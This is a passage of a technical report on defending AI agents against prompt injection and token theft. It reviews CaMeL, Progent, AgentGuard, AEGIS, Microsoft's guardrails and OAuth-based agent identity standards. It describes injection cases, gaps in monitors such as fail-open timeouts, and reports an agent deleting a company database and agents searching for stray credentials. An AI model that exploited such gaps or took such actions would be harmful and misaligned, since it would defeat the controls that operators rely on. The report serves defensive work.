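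CaMeL also uses more tokens, which raises the cost and usually the waiting time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent. The paper favours a sanitizer that cleans the text returned by tools. The sanitizer used 0.51 times the undefended agent's input tokens, and the paper claims it gives similar or better security. But a sanitizer still has to recognise hostile text, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that it would score worse against attackers who adapt to it.

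*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL design whose agent operates a computer through its screen. The overhead rises to 6.57 times when a second model cross-checks what the first one saw, and an attack through the screen image still got past that check.

CaMeL's data tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a case in which a plan changes a variable only if a secret meets some condition. When the condition fails, the variable stays the same and CaMeL adds no secrecy label, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. An attacker would need a plan with this structure, and the model that writes the plans never reads the attacker's text, so the flaw is probably hard to exploit. Still, CaMeL's designers had no proof that their tracking was sound, and they called formalisation a crucial direction for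 further work. Garby and colleagues have since produced a machine-checked proof for their own system.

Another limitation is that CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software turns the plan into a map of every path it could take, and then tests rules written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. For the invoice agent, a rule could be:

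A[¬submit_payment U clerk_approved]

This means that on every path, a clerk must approve a payment before it happens. If a plan breaks the rule, the software shows the privileged model the offending path and requests a new plan. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans for an agent working in a SOC, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap is unsurprising because the seven plans were meant to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express. The check can also save time by rejecting a bad plan before the agent has done an hour of work.

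### Progent: permissions that need approval to grow

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between it and its tools. The check enforces a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

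A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. That would be risky on its own, since an injected email might persuade the model to add a permission. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ counts as a narrowing when:

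A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, software that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, and any other change needs approval, so the permissions can't grow between approvals.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy model requests more tools. One of those emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the policy model follows it, it requests permission to send email. Both requests come from text in an email, and the solver correctly reports both as expansions, but someone still has to approve the first and refuse the second.

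On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both. For these tests, Shi and colleagues chose the worst case, in which the approver accepts every expansion. The solver can't stop an expansion that the approver always accepts, so most of the protection must have come from the policy model writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the policies, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero.

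*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own policy. The approval step guards against this as long as the approver reads the requests. Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so the approver may have few to read. But an office with thousands of tasks a day could produce a long queue, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them closely.

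### AgentGuard: rules, a second model and a reviewer

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to be added to a company's existing agents. It uses attribute-based access control, which decides each request based on the properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. A policy can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the destination address, and what the agent has already done in the session. For example, a company could let an invoice agent submit payments under £5,000, but require a review if the agent had contacted an unfamiliar address earlier in the session.

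A small client between the agent and its tools acts as the enforcement point, and a central server acts as the decision point. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code, and one server can handle many agents on different machines. Administrators can write policies in AgentGuard's own rule language or fill in forms on a web page. The page also shows recent calls and the rules that matched them, which would help a SOC see why the server allowed or refused each action.

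The server can apply fixed rules, ask a language model, or send the call to a person. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, argues for using a model as well as rules. He divides dangerous actions into those with a recognisable form, such as a command to delete a whole disk, and those that look legitimate. For example, a request that sends stolen data to a server can look the same as one that sends routine performance data. Yang's extra rules for cloud systems raised overall accuracy on new examples from 48% to 56%, but accuracy didn't change for data and database threats or for attacks through software suppliers. Language models from two providers scored about 84% to 85%.

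Yang concludes that rules can't separate such pairs "by construction", which is true of rules that consider only an action's form. But by his own account the pairs differ in destination, content or scope, and AgentGuard's rules can check destinations against an approved list. CaMeL's labels add information that isn't visible in the action itself. A model is most useful for the remaining cases, such as misuse of an approved destination. Yang, the sole author, tested his own system on curated examples, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the percentages.

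Luo and colleagues report no test set, attacks, task completion or delay for AgentGuard. They compare it with ten other systems on a list of features they chose, and it comes out ahead. They don't say whether the client allows or blocks calls when it can't reach the server, which a company would need to know before letting the agent make payments. The client can only check calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run its own code and holds a credential for the finance system might be able to bypass it.

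### AEGIS: watching agents on a supercomputer

The problem is harder at supercomputing centres. Researchers share file systems and sometimes machines, so an agent may read a file that a stranger has planted. The agent also runs with all the permissions of the researcher who started it, and it needs an encrypted connection to its language model, which could carry stolen data. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called AEGIS for these centres.

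AEGIS checks an agent's behaviour, whereas attestation usually means proof of what software a machine is running. Such proof doesn't help much against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still running the right software. Each agent has a profile that lists the files it may open, the servers it may contact, the tools it may use, and limits on data, memory and running time. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

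On each machine, probes in the operating system record when the agent opens a file, connects to a server or starts a program. Every second, AEGIS sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes a file that another soon reads, because two hijacked agents could pass data this way while each looked harmless alone.

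AEGIS doesn't approve actions in advance, so it is closer to threat detection and response than CaMeL or Progent are. On a real 256-core machine, it detected each of four attacks in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second, which would be too late to stop a payment. Before detection, the attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, a negligible part of a genomics dataset but enough for a password or an encryption key.

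The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity. The probes added 28% to the running time of a stress test that only read files, but normal jobs should slow down much less. Li and colleagues don't report how many scientific tasks the agents completed. They ran six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, and AEGIS raised no false alarms. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

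In simulated runs of the same four attacks, AEGIS caught all four, while a strict sandbox and two other conventional defences each caught two. When the researchers switched off any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed one attack. The test therefore had about one attack for each check, so it gives little idea of how AEGIS would handle an attack that its designers hadn't thought of. One of the four checks, which looks for known injection patterns, is off by default.

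### Which results can be compared

| System | Test | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5, run by Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97; no undefended agent for comparison | No attacks in this run | 2.82× input and 2.73× output tokens, from a separate GPT-4o test |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About the same with and without | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | Approval needed for 6% of policy updates |
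| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | About the same with and without | 70.3% without, 3.9% with | No separate figure |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% without, 60.8% with | 31.5% without, 0.6% with | No figure given here |
| AgentGuard | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AEGIS | Four attacks of the designers' own | Not measured; no alerts in 42 harmless actions | All four started; AEGIS detected all four | About 0.5 seconds to detect; under 0.055% of processor capacity |

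The figures with and without a defence in a single row are comparable, because the same researchers used the same model and tasks. Comparisons between rows are mostly unreliable. Progent's 1.0% and SecureClaw's 0.6% come from the same benchmark, but the undefended agents differed too. The choice of model can matter more than the defence. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

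The trade-off between security and task completion is also hard to compare across studies. SecureClaw lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by about nine percentage points, while Progent lowered it by almost nothing. But Progent's tests allowed the common read-only tools from the start and accepted every request for more permissions, which made tasks easier to finish. A company that refused most of those requests would probably see more tasks fail.

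### Objections and the designers' replies

Someone has to write the policies. The invoice policy has only four lines, but its writer had to know how the company pays suppliers, and a false invoice still got through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticizes Progent on the same grounds, calling manual policy writing error-prone.

The designers mainly respond by having a language model draft the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues have a model pick out what a request requires, using fixed forms such as "B only after A", and ordinary code then turns its answer into logical rules. The model identified the right actions for 88 of AgentDojo's 97 requests. That is a good start for a draft, but nine wrong policies are too many for payments. Li and colleagues likewise want a person to review the profiles when the stakes are high. The work of writing policies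 is limited, though, because a policy for a tool can cover every task that uses it, so a company can write one payment policy for all its invoices.

Open-ended tasks are harder for these systems to handle. CaMeL's privileged model can write a plan for "Pay this invoice" but not for "Deal with my inbox", because the right steps for the inbox depend on emails that the model isn't allowed to read. Progent can handle such a task by asking for permissions along the way, but then a person has to get involved, which the agent was supposed to avoid. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests matching the strictness of enforcement to the risk. Garby and colleagues let a program declare an untrusted value trusted, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find later. When Ma and Schmid's system refuses an agent's request, it suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking for approval.

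These replies seem adequate for much office work, where an agent can read and draft freely if strict policies cover the few actions that move money, share data or delete records. The replies are less convincing for an agent that writes and runs its own code, since almost anything it does might be one of those actions.

The designers largely concede that permitted actions can still do harm. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring one seller's product among several valid options. Ma and Schmid don't claim that their policy allows only actions the user wanted.

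A policy can still limit the damage. If the company capped automatic payments at £10,000 per supplier per month, the dishonest supplier could get two false invoices of £4,800 each paid automatically, but a third would exceed the cap and go to a clerk. AgentGuard's rules can use a session's history, but a monthly cap belongs in the finance system, which records every payment, whichever agent or employee requested it.

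## The Salesloft Drift token theft and the identity of AI agents

CaMeL, Progent and AgentGuard all check what an agent asks its tools to do. Someone with the agent's credentials can skip the agent and use the tools directly. In August 2025 an attacker did this to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Drift belonged to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and the attacker used Drift's access to copy those records.

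Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This is the usual figure for the damage, but it isn't a count of confirmed thefts. The attacker also tried to use a stolen token against Okta, an identity-software company, and failed.

### How the attacker got the tokens

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user or administrator give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, which it presents with each request, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The attacker stole both access tokens and refresh tokens.

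Salesloft's updates on the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center* explain how the attacker got the tokens, which neither Google's advisory nor the FBI's does. The updates rely on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

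According to Salesloft's own timeline, the attacker got into Drift's AWS environment, so some retellings are wrong to say that nobody breached Drift itself. They may come from Salesloft's statement, reported by SecurityWeek, that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift.

The step from GitHub to AWS is less clear. Mandiant reported in its closing summary that the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and copied some that programs read at startup. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could also get into AWS, which fits Mandiant's findings. But CyberScoop pointed out after the September update that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker first got into GitHub, and Mandiant didn't explain it in its later summary either.

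SpecterOps also notes that customers saw Drift as an approved Salesforce app, but Salesloft stored the app's tokens. Customers had therefore agreed, probably without noticing, to let the safety of their Salesforce records depend on Salesloft's cloud security.

### Five days inside Cloudflare's records

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. They judge that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the copied data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support tickets can contain such credentials because customers paste them in when something breaks.

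Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed timeline of the attack on it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system late on 12 August and spent much of the next two days learning how its records were organised. The attacker counted the support cases on 16 August and exported their text the next morning, in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but enough logs survived for Cloudflare to reconstruct what had happened. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (credentials that let software use its services) in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

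A SOC had about four and a half days between the first login and the export, whereas in EchoLeak the data left as soon as the answer appeared. The login came from an unfamiliar address, and a website chatbot has little reason to survey a company's whole support system. Cloudflare now recommends alerts for large exports and unfamiliar locations, but acknowledges that logs of connections between outside services can be hard to collect.

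Cloudflare learned of the theft from its suppliers. On 20 August Salesloft announced that it had "detected a security issue" in Drift. Salesforce told The Register that it had seen "unusual activity" where customers had connected Drift (Jones, 2025). In these statements, neither company described the activity or said which of them noticed it first.

The same day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms the date and says the revocation ended the attacker's access through the app. By then the attacker had finished its attack on Cloudflare, and Salesforce and Salesloft did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August.

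The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September and replaced the keys behind its OAuth connections. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

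### Why no guardrail on the model could have helped

A guardrail can check only what passes through it. The attacker's machines sent requests directly to Salesforce, which accepted them because the tokens were valid. The attacker never sent Drift's model a message, and the model never proposed a tool call, so even a perfect prompt injection detector would have had no text to examine.

Another filter, one that detected and masked API tokens in Cloudflare's support tickets, might have reduced the number of secrets the attacker copied. That filter would apply to stored records, though, and would be just as useful if no customer had ever used an AI agent.

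Access control failed both at Salesloft, which didn't keep the tokens out of the attacker's hands, and at most of its customers, whose Salesforce accounts let anyone who held a token use it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes a stricter setting that blocked the attacker. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, so Salesforce rejected the stolen token when the attacker tried to use it from another address. Okta could restrict connections this way because Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift uses. Okta says that the restrictions took significant effort to set up and that many cloud services don't offer them.

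### A separate identity for each agent

An IP allowlist limits where a token can be used. Newer identity mechanisms try to tie the token to a particular program doing a particular job, which requires the program to have its own identity.

Many AI agents don't have their own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes people sharing their passwords with agents, or running agents on their computers under their own user accounts. Nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent did something. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a recorded link to the user or system that operates it.

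Drift already had a separate identity in many customers' Salesforce accounts, which didn't prevent the theft but did help afterwards. Google could tell customers to look for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, and Cloudflare could disable that user without locking out any employees.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives identities to running programs, or workloads. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/agents/accounts-payable`. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks facts about a program, such as which machine it runs on and how it started, then issues a short-lived signed document with the program's identity and renews it automatically. Since the program proves its identity by what it is and where it runs, nobody has to store a password for it in a code repository. This is relevant to the start of the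 Salesloft case, when the attacker looked for stored secrets.

### Limiting what a token can do

OAuth tokens carry scopes, which are labels for what the holder may do, such as "read cases". A chatbot that passes visitors' questions to a support team presumably needs to create cases and look up a few, but it probably doesn't need to export them all.

Scopes are often too coarse for agents. A scope such as "may submit payments" doesn't specify a supplier or an amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension of OAuth, replaces the scope with a structured description, so an agent can request permission to pay one supplier up to a stated sum. The service that receives the token still has to enforce those limits.

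A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. NIST points out that short-lived agents are common, but that not everyone who deploys them realises the agents' credentials should be short-lived too. Refresh tokens can undo the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because a thief who can use one gets new access tokens as the old ones expire.

Both kinds are usually bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tie an access token to a key that the agent holds. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. The server that issues the access token puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the agent sends a short proof, signed with the private key, that specifies the request's address and method, the time, and the token. The receiving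 service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A copied token fails this check unless the thief can also sign a new proof.

Okta, which sells DPoP support, says DPoP prevents the replay of stolen tokens, the central problem in the Drift theft. That is true only if the private keys are stored more securely than the tokens. The attacker was inside Drift's AWS environment and could have taken both if Salesloft had stored them together. Special hardware or a key-management service can sign proofs without releasing the key. An intruder might still be able to request signatures, but only until Salesloft cut off the intruder's access.

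### One payment, from the user to the finance system

Suppose Priya, who works in finance, asks the accounts-payable agent to pay supplier 118's £4,200 invoice, number 3071. She has signed in through OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth, so the agent's software holds a token that identifies her. SPIRE has issued the agent its own identity document.

At 10:00 the agent sends both to the company's authorization server, with an RAR description of the payment and a proof signed with its private key. The server checks that Priya may pay this supplier and that the agent may act for her. It then issues an access token, simplified here:

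```
on behalf of:   Priya
acting:         accounts-payable agent
valid at:       finance gateway
permission:     pay invoice 3071, supplier 118, up to £4,200
expires:        10:10
key:            fingerprint of the agent's public key
```

The first two lines record delegation. If the agent had used Priya's own token, the log would show only Priya. The permission should be no larger than what her rights, the agent's rights and the task have in common:

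P = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is what Priya may do, A is what the agent may do, and T is what the task needs. If Priya may pay up to £20,000 and the agent up to £5,000, the token still allows only the £4,200 the task needs. OAuth doesn't calculate this limit automatically, so someone has to configure the server to do it.

The agent sends the payment to the finance gateway, along with the access token and a new proof:

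```
request:    submit a payment at the finance gateway
time:       10:01:07
token:      fingerprint of the access token
number:     a random value, used once
signature:  made with the agent's private key
```

Behind the gateway, several programs may handle the payment, and each needs to know what Priya authorized. Passing the access token along would give every one of them something worth stealing. Transaction Tokens are an attempt to solve this. As Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe it, the gateway gives the access token to a special service and receives a signed token for this one transaction. The token lasts minutes at most, and nobody can alter its contents without breaking the signature:

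```
transaction:  a unique number
user:         Priya
agent:        accounts-payable agent
purpose:      submit payment
details:      invoice 3071, supplier 118, £4,200
caller:       network address of the original request
expires:      10:03
```

The line for the agent follows a separate proposal, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026). Its April version adds an "actor", the agent that performs the action, and a "principal", the person or system that started it. The principal can be a system because many agents run on a schedule, with no user present.

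Before paying, the payment program consults the company's policy decision point. AuthZEN's Authorization API gives that question a standard form:

```
who:      accounts-payable agent, for Priya
action:   submit payment
what:     supplier 118's registered account
context:  £4,200, invoice 3071, 10:01
answer:   allow
```

With a common format, a company can replace its decision point without rewriting every program that queries it. The decision point can also account for changes since the authorization server issued the access token. If the SOC suspended the agent at 10:00:30, the decision point should return "deny", even though the access token has nine minutes left.

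Transaction Tokens wouldn't have stopped the Drift thief. They protect calls between programs inside one organisation, after the gateway has accepted an access token. If a stolen access token still worked, the gateway would obtain a Transaction Token for the thief's request as it does for any other. The thief would never hold the Transaction Token but would still get the response.

### What a thief gains from each kind of token

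| Situation | Long-lived bearer token | Ten-minute token bound to a key |
|---|---|---|
| The thief copies only the token | It works from any machine the service accepts, possibly for months | The service refuses it, because the thief can't sign a proof |
| The thief copies the token and the key | No key is needed | It works for up to ten minutes, or longer if the thief can use the key to get more tokens |
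| The thief controls the agent's machine | The thief can copy the token and keep using it after losing the machine | If the key can't leave the machine, the thief can act only while in control of it |
| The owner discovers the theft | The owner has to find and revoke every affected token | The owner stops issuing new tokens, and the old ones expire within ten minutes |

Cloudflare's timeline shows why a short token lifetime isn't enough without the key. The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. If a thief steals a ten-minute bearer token at a random moment in its life, enough time remains for that export about two times in three. The days of preparation would have been harder, because the thief would have had to keep returning to Drift's servers for new tokens. But the preparation may not have been necessary, and a less careful thief could have skipped it.

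A token's scope matters in every row. A key-bound token that can read all support cases is still dangerous if a thief controls the machine it is on, while a bearer token that can only create a new case is of little use to someone who steals it.

### Finished standards and drafts

A company can build much of this chain from published standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has approved and published several of them under the label "Proposed Standard". Companies can rely on these despite the provisional-sounding label.

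| Mechanism | Status | Use in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF standard since 2012; version 2.1 is still a draft | Issues the access token |
| SPIFFE | Published specification from an open-source project, not an IETF standard | Identifies the agent |
| RAR | IETF Proposed Standard since 2023 | Describes the permitted payment |
| DPoP | IETF Proposed Standard since September 2023 | Ties the token to the agent's key |
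| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 | Final Specification since January 2026 | Asks the decision point for an answer |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF working group draft, revised July 2026 | Carries Priya's authorization between internal programs |
| Transaction Tokens for agents | One person's draft, revised May 2026 | Names the agent and whoever started the task |

*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) reports that members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, approved the AuthZEN specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. The foundation then announced two AuthZEN drafts in June (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers actions that policy can't authorize yet, for example because somebody still has to approve them. The other covers tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside software.

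The IETF working group plans to submit Transaction Tokens for final review in December 2026. No working group has yet adopted Raut's agent version. A company could try either now but should expect to change its software later.

A different set of standards might have shortened the three-day wait between the revocation on 20 August and Cloudflare's notification. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports on three final specifications that let connected systems warn one another when an account or session changes. If Salesloft, Salesforce and their customers had all used them, Cloudflare's SOC could have received a machine-readable warning on the day of the revocation. The data had already been stolen by then, but Cloudflare could have started replacing its 104 tokens sooner.

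All of this depends on both ends of a connection. A customer can't require proof of possession if the service that holds its data doesn't check for it, and it can't move a vendor's keys into safer hardware. For now, a company that uses a product like Drift may get the most from simple measures the FBI recommends, such as restricting network addresses, monitoring how applications use APIs, and reviewing outside integrations.

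### PocketOS: a deletion without a thief

Too much access can do harm even when nobody steals anything. In 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a software company. No attacker was involved, but the agent had access that let it delete the data.

A company can guard against destructive requests from the rightful agent by issuing it a token without permission to delete. Proof of possession doesn't stop such a request, because the agent can sign the proof, and a ten-minute token lifetime helps little, since a deletion may take seconds. An agent that writes code or fixes faults seldom needs to remove a live database, and when it does, the company can issue a separate permission for that one database. The company should also keep backups under credentials that the agent can't reach, so that one mistake doesn't destroy both the database and its copies.

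NIST warns in its August post that agents with broad access may delete whole datasets in pursuit of a goal, and that an agent with narrow access may search for a forgotten credential with wider permissions and use it. Key-bound tokens help with the second risk. An agent that finds another program's bearer token in a file can use it immediately, but it can't use a key-bound token without that program's key.

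### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's post is part of a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. NIST introduced the project publicly in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

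The concept paper consists mostly of questions. These include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to link its identity to a person's, how to keep tamper-proof logs, and how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, MCP and two others for managing accounts and access rules. The paper also covers tracking where prompts and data came from, which is similar to what CaMeL's labels do.

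Booth and colleagues suggest three settings for a demonstration: agents that help office staff, agents that analyse security information, and agents that write and deploy software. They exclude systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions, so the Copilot design behind EchoLeak would fall outside the project. They also leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, because a company has more control over its own agents. A product like Drift doesn't fit clearly into either category, because customers trusted and approved it but another company held the tokens.

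By August the comments had given NIST a clearer list of bad habits, and its post advises against them, including shared passwords, long-lived tokens, excessive permissions, agents that run under a user's local account, and too much reliance on people to approve requests. NIST recommends a sandbox or a similarly restricted environment for agents on local machines. It considers consumer agents a harder problem because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, has begun work on credentials for such agents, but NIST describes that work as early.

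In the post, NIST also treats several of the questions from February as partly settled. It says the essential parts, such as tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service, now exist. It names DPoP, RAR, Transaction Tokens and AuthZEN, none of which was on the concept paper's list of candidates, and it has released draft guidance on managing tokens. NIST still plans to publish a practical guide, and it also plans an online resource hub and more posts, the next on principles for designing agent identity. The advice so far is sound but general. The August post doesn't include any laboratory examples, which companies will need to learn how to connect these standards in a working system.

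### Does identity control what an agent does?

A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The reader argues that agents choose actions by probability, so controls designed for ordinary software won't carry over. Another commenter worries that after approval, an agent may switch tools or pass work to another agent, and that each step may have valid authorization even though the overall task has drifted from what the user wanted.

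The first objection holds for the usual kind of permission. An agent with a token for "submit payments" can pay the wrong supplier even when all its identity documents are valid. A confused deputy also misuses valid permissions, and the PocketOS case shows that an agent can do so without being deceived.

But when an agent's permissions are narrow enough, controlling its reach comes close to controlling what it does. Priya's token allows one payment to one supplier, up to a set amount. The agent could still pay too early, or pay for goods that never arrived, but it can't send £50,000 to a stranger. Tulshibagwale and colleagues likewise want a Transaction Token's purpose to be as narrow as the organisation can make it.

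Giving an agent a narrow token works well when the user knows the action beforehand, but much less well for open-ended tasks such as "deal with my inbox". An authorization server could issue a new narrow token for each step, but then something has to decide whether the step serves the user's purpose. A policy check on each action can make part of that decision, but asking a person to approve every step soon leads to careless approvals.

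Short-lived tokens create regular opportunities to check for drift between steps. If an agent must return to the authorization server every ten minutes, or for each new tool, the server can check for signs that the task has changed. It can detect only the signs it has been configured to look for, such as a payment agent requesting access to personnel files. It won't detect an agent that misuses its usual tools, because every token will look correct.

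Although an agent's identity doesn't reveal its intentions, it makes the other controls more useful. A finance system can enforce a monthly cap on an agent's payments only if it can identify which agent made them, and a SOC can't cut off one agent among hundreds if they all share an account.

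## Microsoft's security products: turning guardrail events into alerts

A SOC can't cut off an agent until someone notices that it has gone wrong. A guardrail often detects the first sign, but the developers who run it may never pass its logs to the SOC. Microsoft makes a prompt filter, a threat detection system and an identity service, and documents how they connect, so its products are a useful example of combining the three. Microsoft (2026) warns that a manipulated agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, so access control alone isn't enough.

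### From a flagged prompt to an incident

Prompt Shields is a filter that checks text for attacks on models hosted in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Depending on the customer's settings, it either blocks a suspicious prompt or marks it and lets it through. Defender for Cloud, which watches for attacks on a customer's cloud systems, then picks up the result and raises an alert. These alerts depend on Azure's content filter, so opting out of the filter can weaken detection, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the feature.

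Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists separate alerts for attempts that Prompt Shields blocked and attempts that it detected but let through because of its settings or low confidence. Both have medium severity, while a connection from Tor, an anonymity network, has high severity. An attempt that got through is more urgent than a blocked one because the model has read the text and may have acted on it, so a SOC that works through its alerts in order of severity should raise the priority of unblocked attempts.

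Some alerts concern what the model does. One flags passwords or other credentials in a model's answer, and another flags an application's unusual attempts to use a tool. A third, still in preview, flags kinds of sensitive data that haven't appeared in the application's conversations before. It doesn't work immediately on new systems because it first needs a baseline of normal activity. Such alerts give defenders a second chance to detect an attack when a hostile email reads like office mail, as Aim Labs' email to Copilot did.

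Defender's web portal combines related alerts from Microsoft's security products into an incident. Microsoft says a graph shows the analyst which users, agents and systems are involved and how far the damage could spread. The analyst can also search the agent's activity alongside other security records. Appel, who walked through a preview version, recommends managing AI alerts in this portal rather than in Defender for Cloud. He notes that the preview scanned only text, so it would have missed instructions hidden in an image or a recording.

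### A check before each tool call

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming, can also send each tool call to an outside system for approval. That system can be Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. The outside system acts as the decision point, and Copilot Studio acts as the enforcement point. Copilot Studio does not run this check for older "classic" agents.

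Microsoft's instructions for developers specify what Copilot Studio sends. For the accounts-payable agent, the request might look like this in simplified form:

```
user's request:    pay new invoices
earlier results:   the invoice; the supplier's record from the register
proposed tool:     submit payment
proposed values:   account number from the invoice, £4,200
identities:        agent, user, conversation, step in the plan
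```

The outside system returns "allow" or "block" and can add a reason. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent proposes a message to the customer's real address with a blind copy to a stranger. The system blocks the message because of the blind copy. The request for the invoice payment contains both account numbers, so the system could apply the rule that compares them.

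When Defender blocks a call, the agent stops and the user sees a notice. Alerts and incidents appear in the portal only if the customer has switched on a separate Microsoft 365 connector, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. Without the connector, Defender still blocks calls, but an attacker could keep trying without the SOC finding out.

### When the check doesn't answer

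The outside system has one second to reply. That is little time for a language model to respond, yet an agent that makes 20 tool calls could still spend up to 20 seconds waiting. If no reply arrives in time, the agent "assumes approval", as Microsoft put it when announcing the feature, so the default is to fail open.

An administrator can change the setting to block instead. The documentation says this setting covers both errors and late replies, but a note on the same page says the agent goes ahead after one second and mentions no exception. The note probably describes the default, but a company that relies on blocking should test it with a checker that deliberately answers late.

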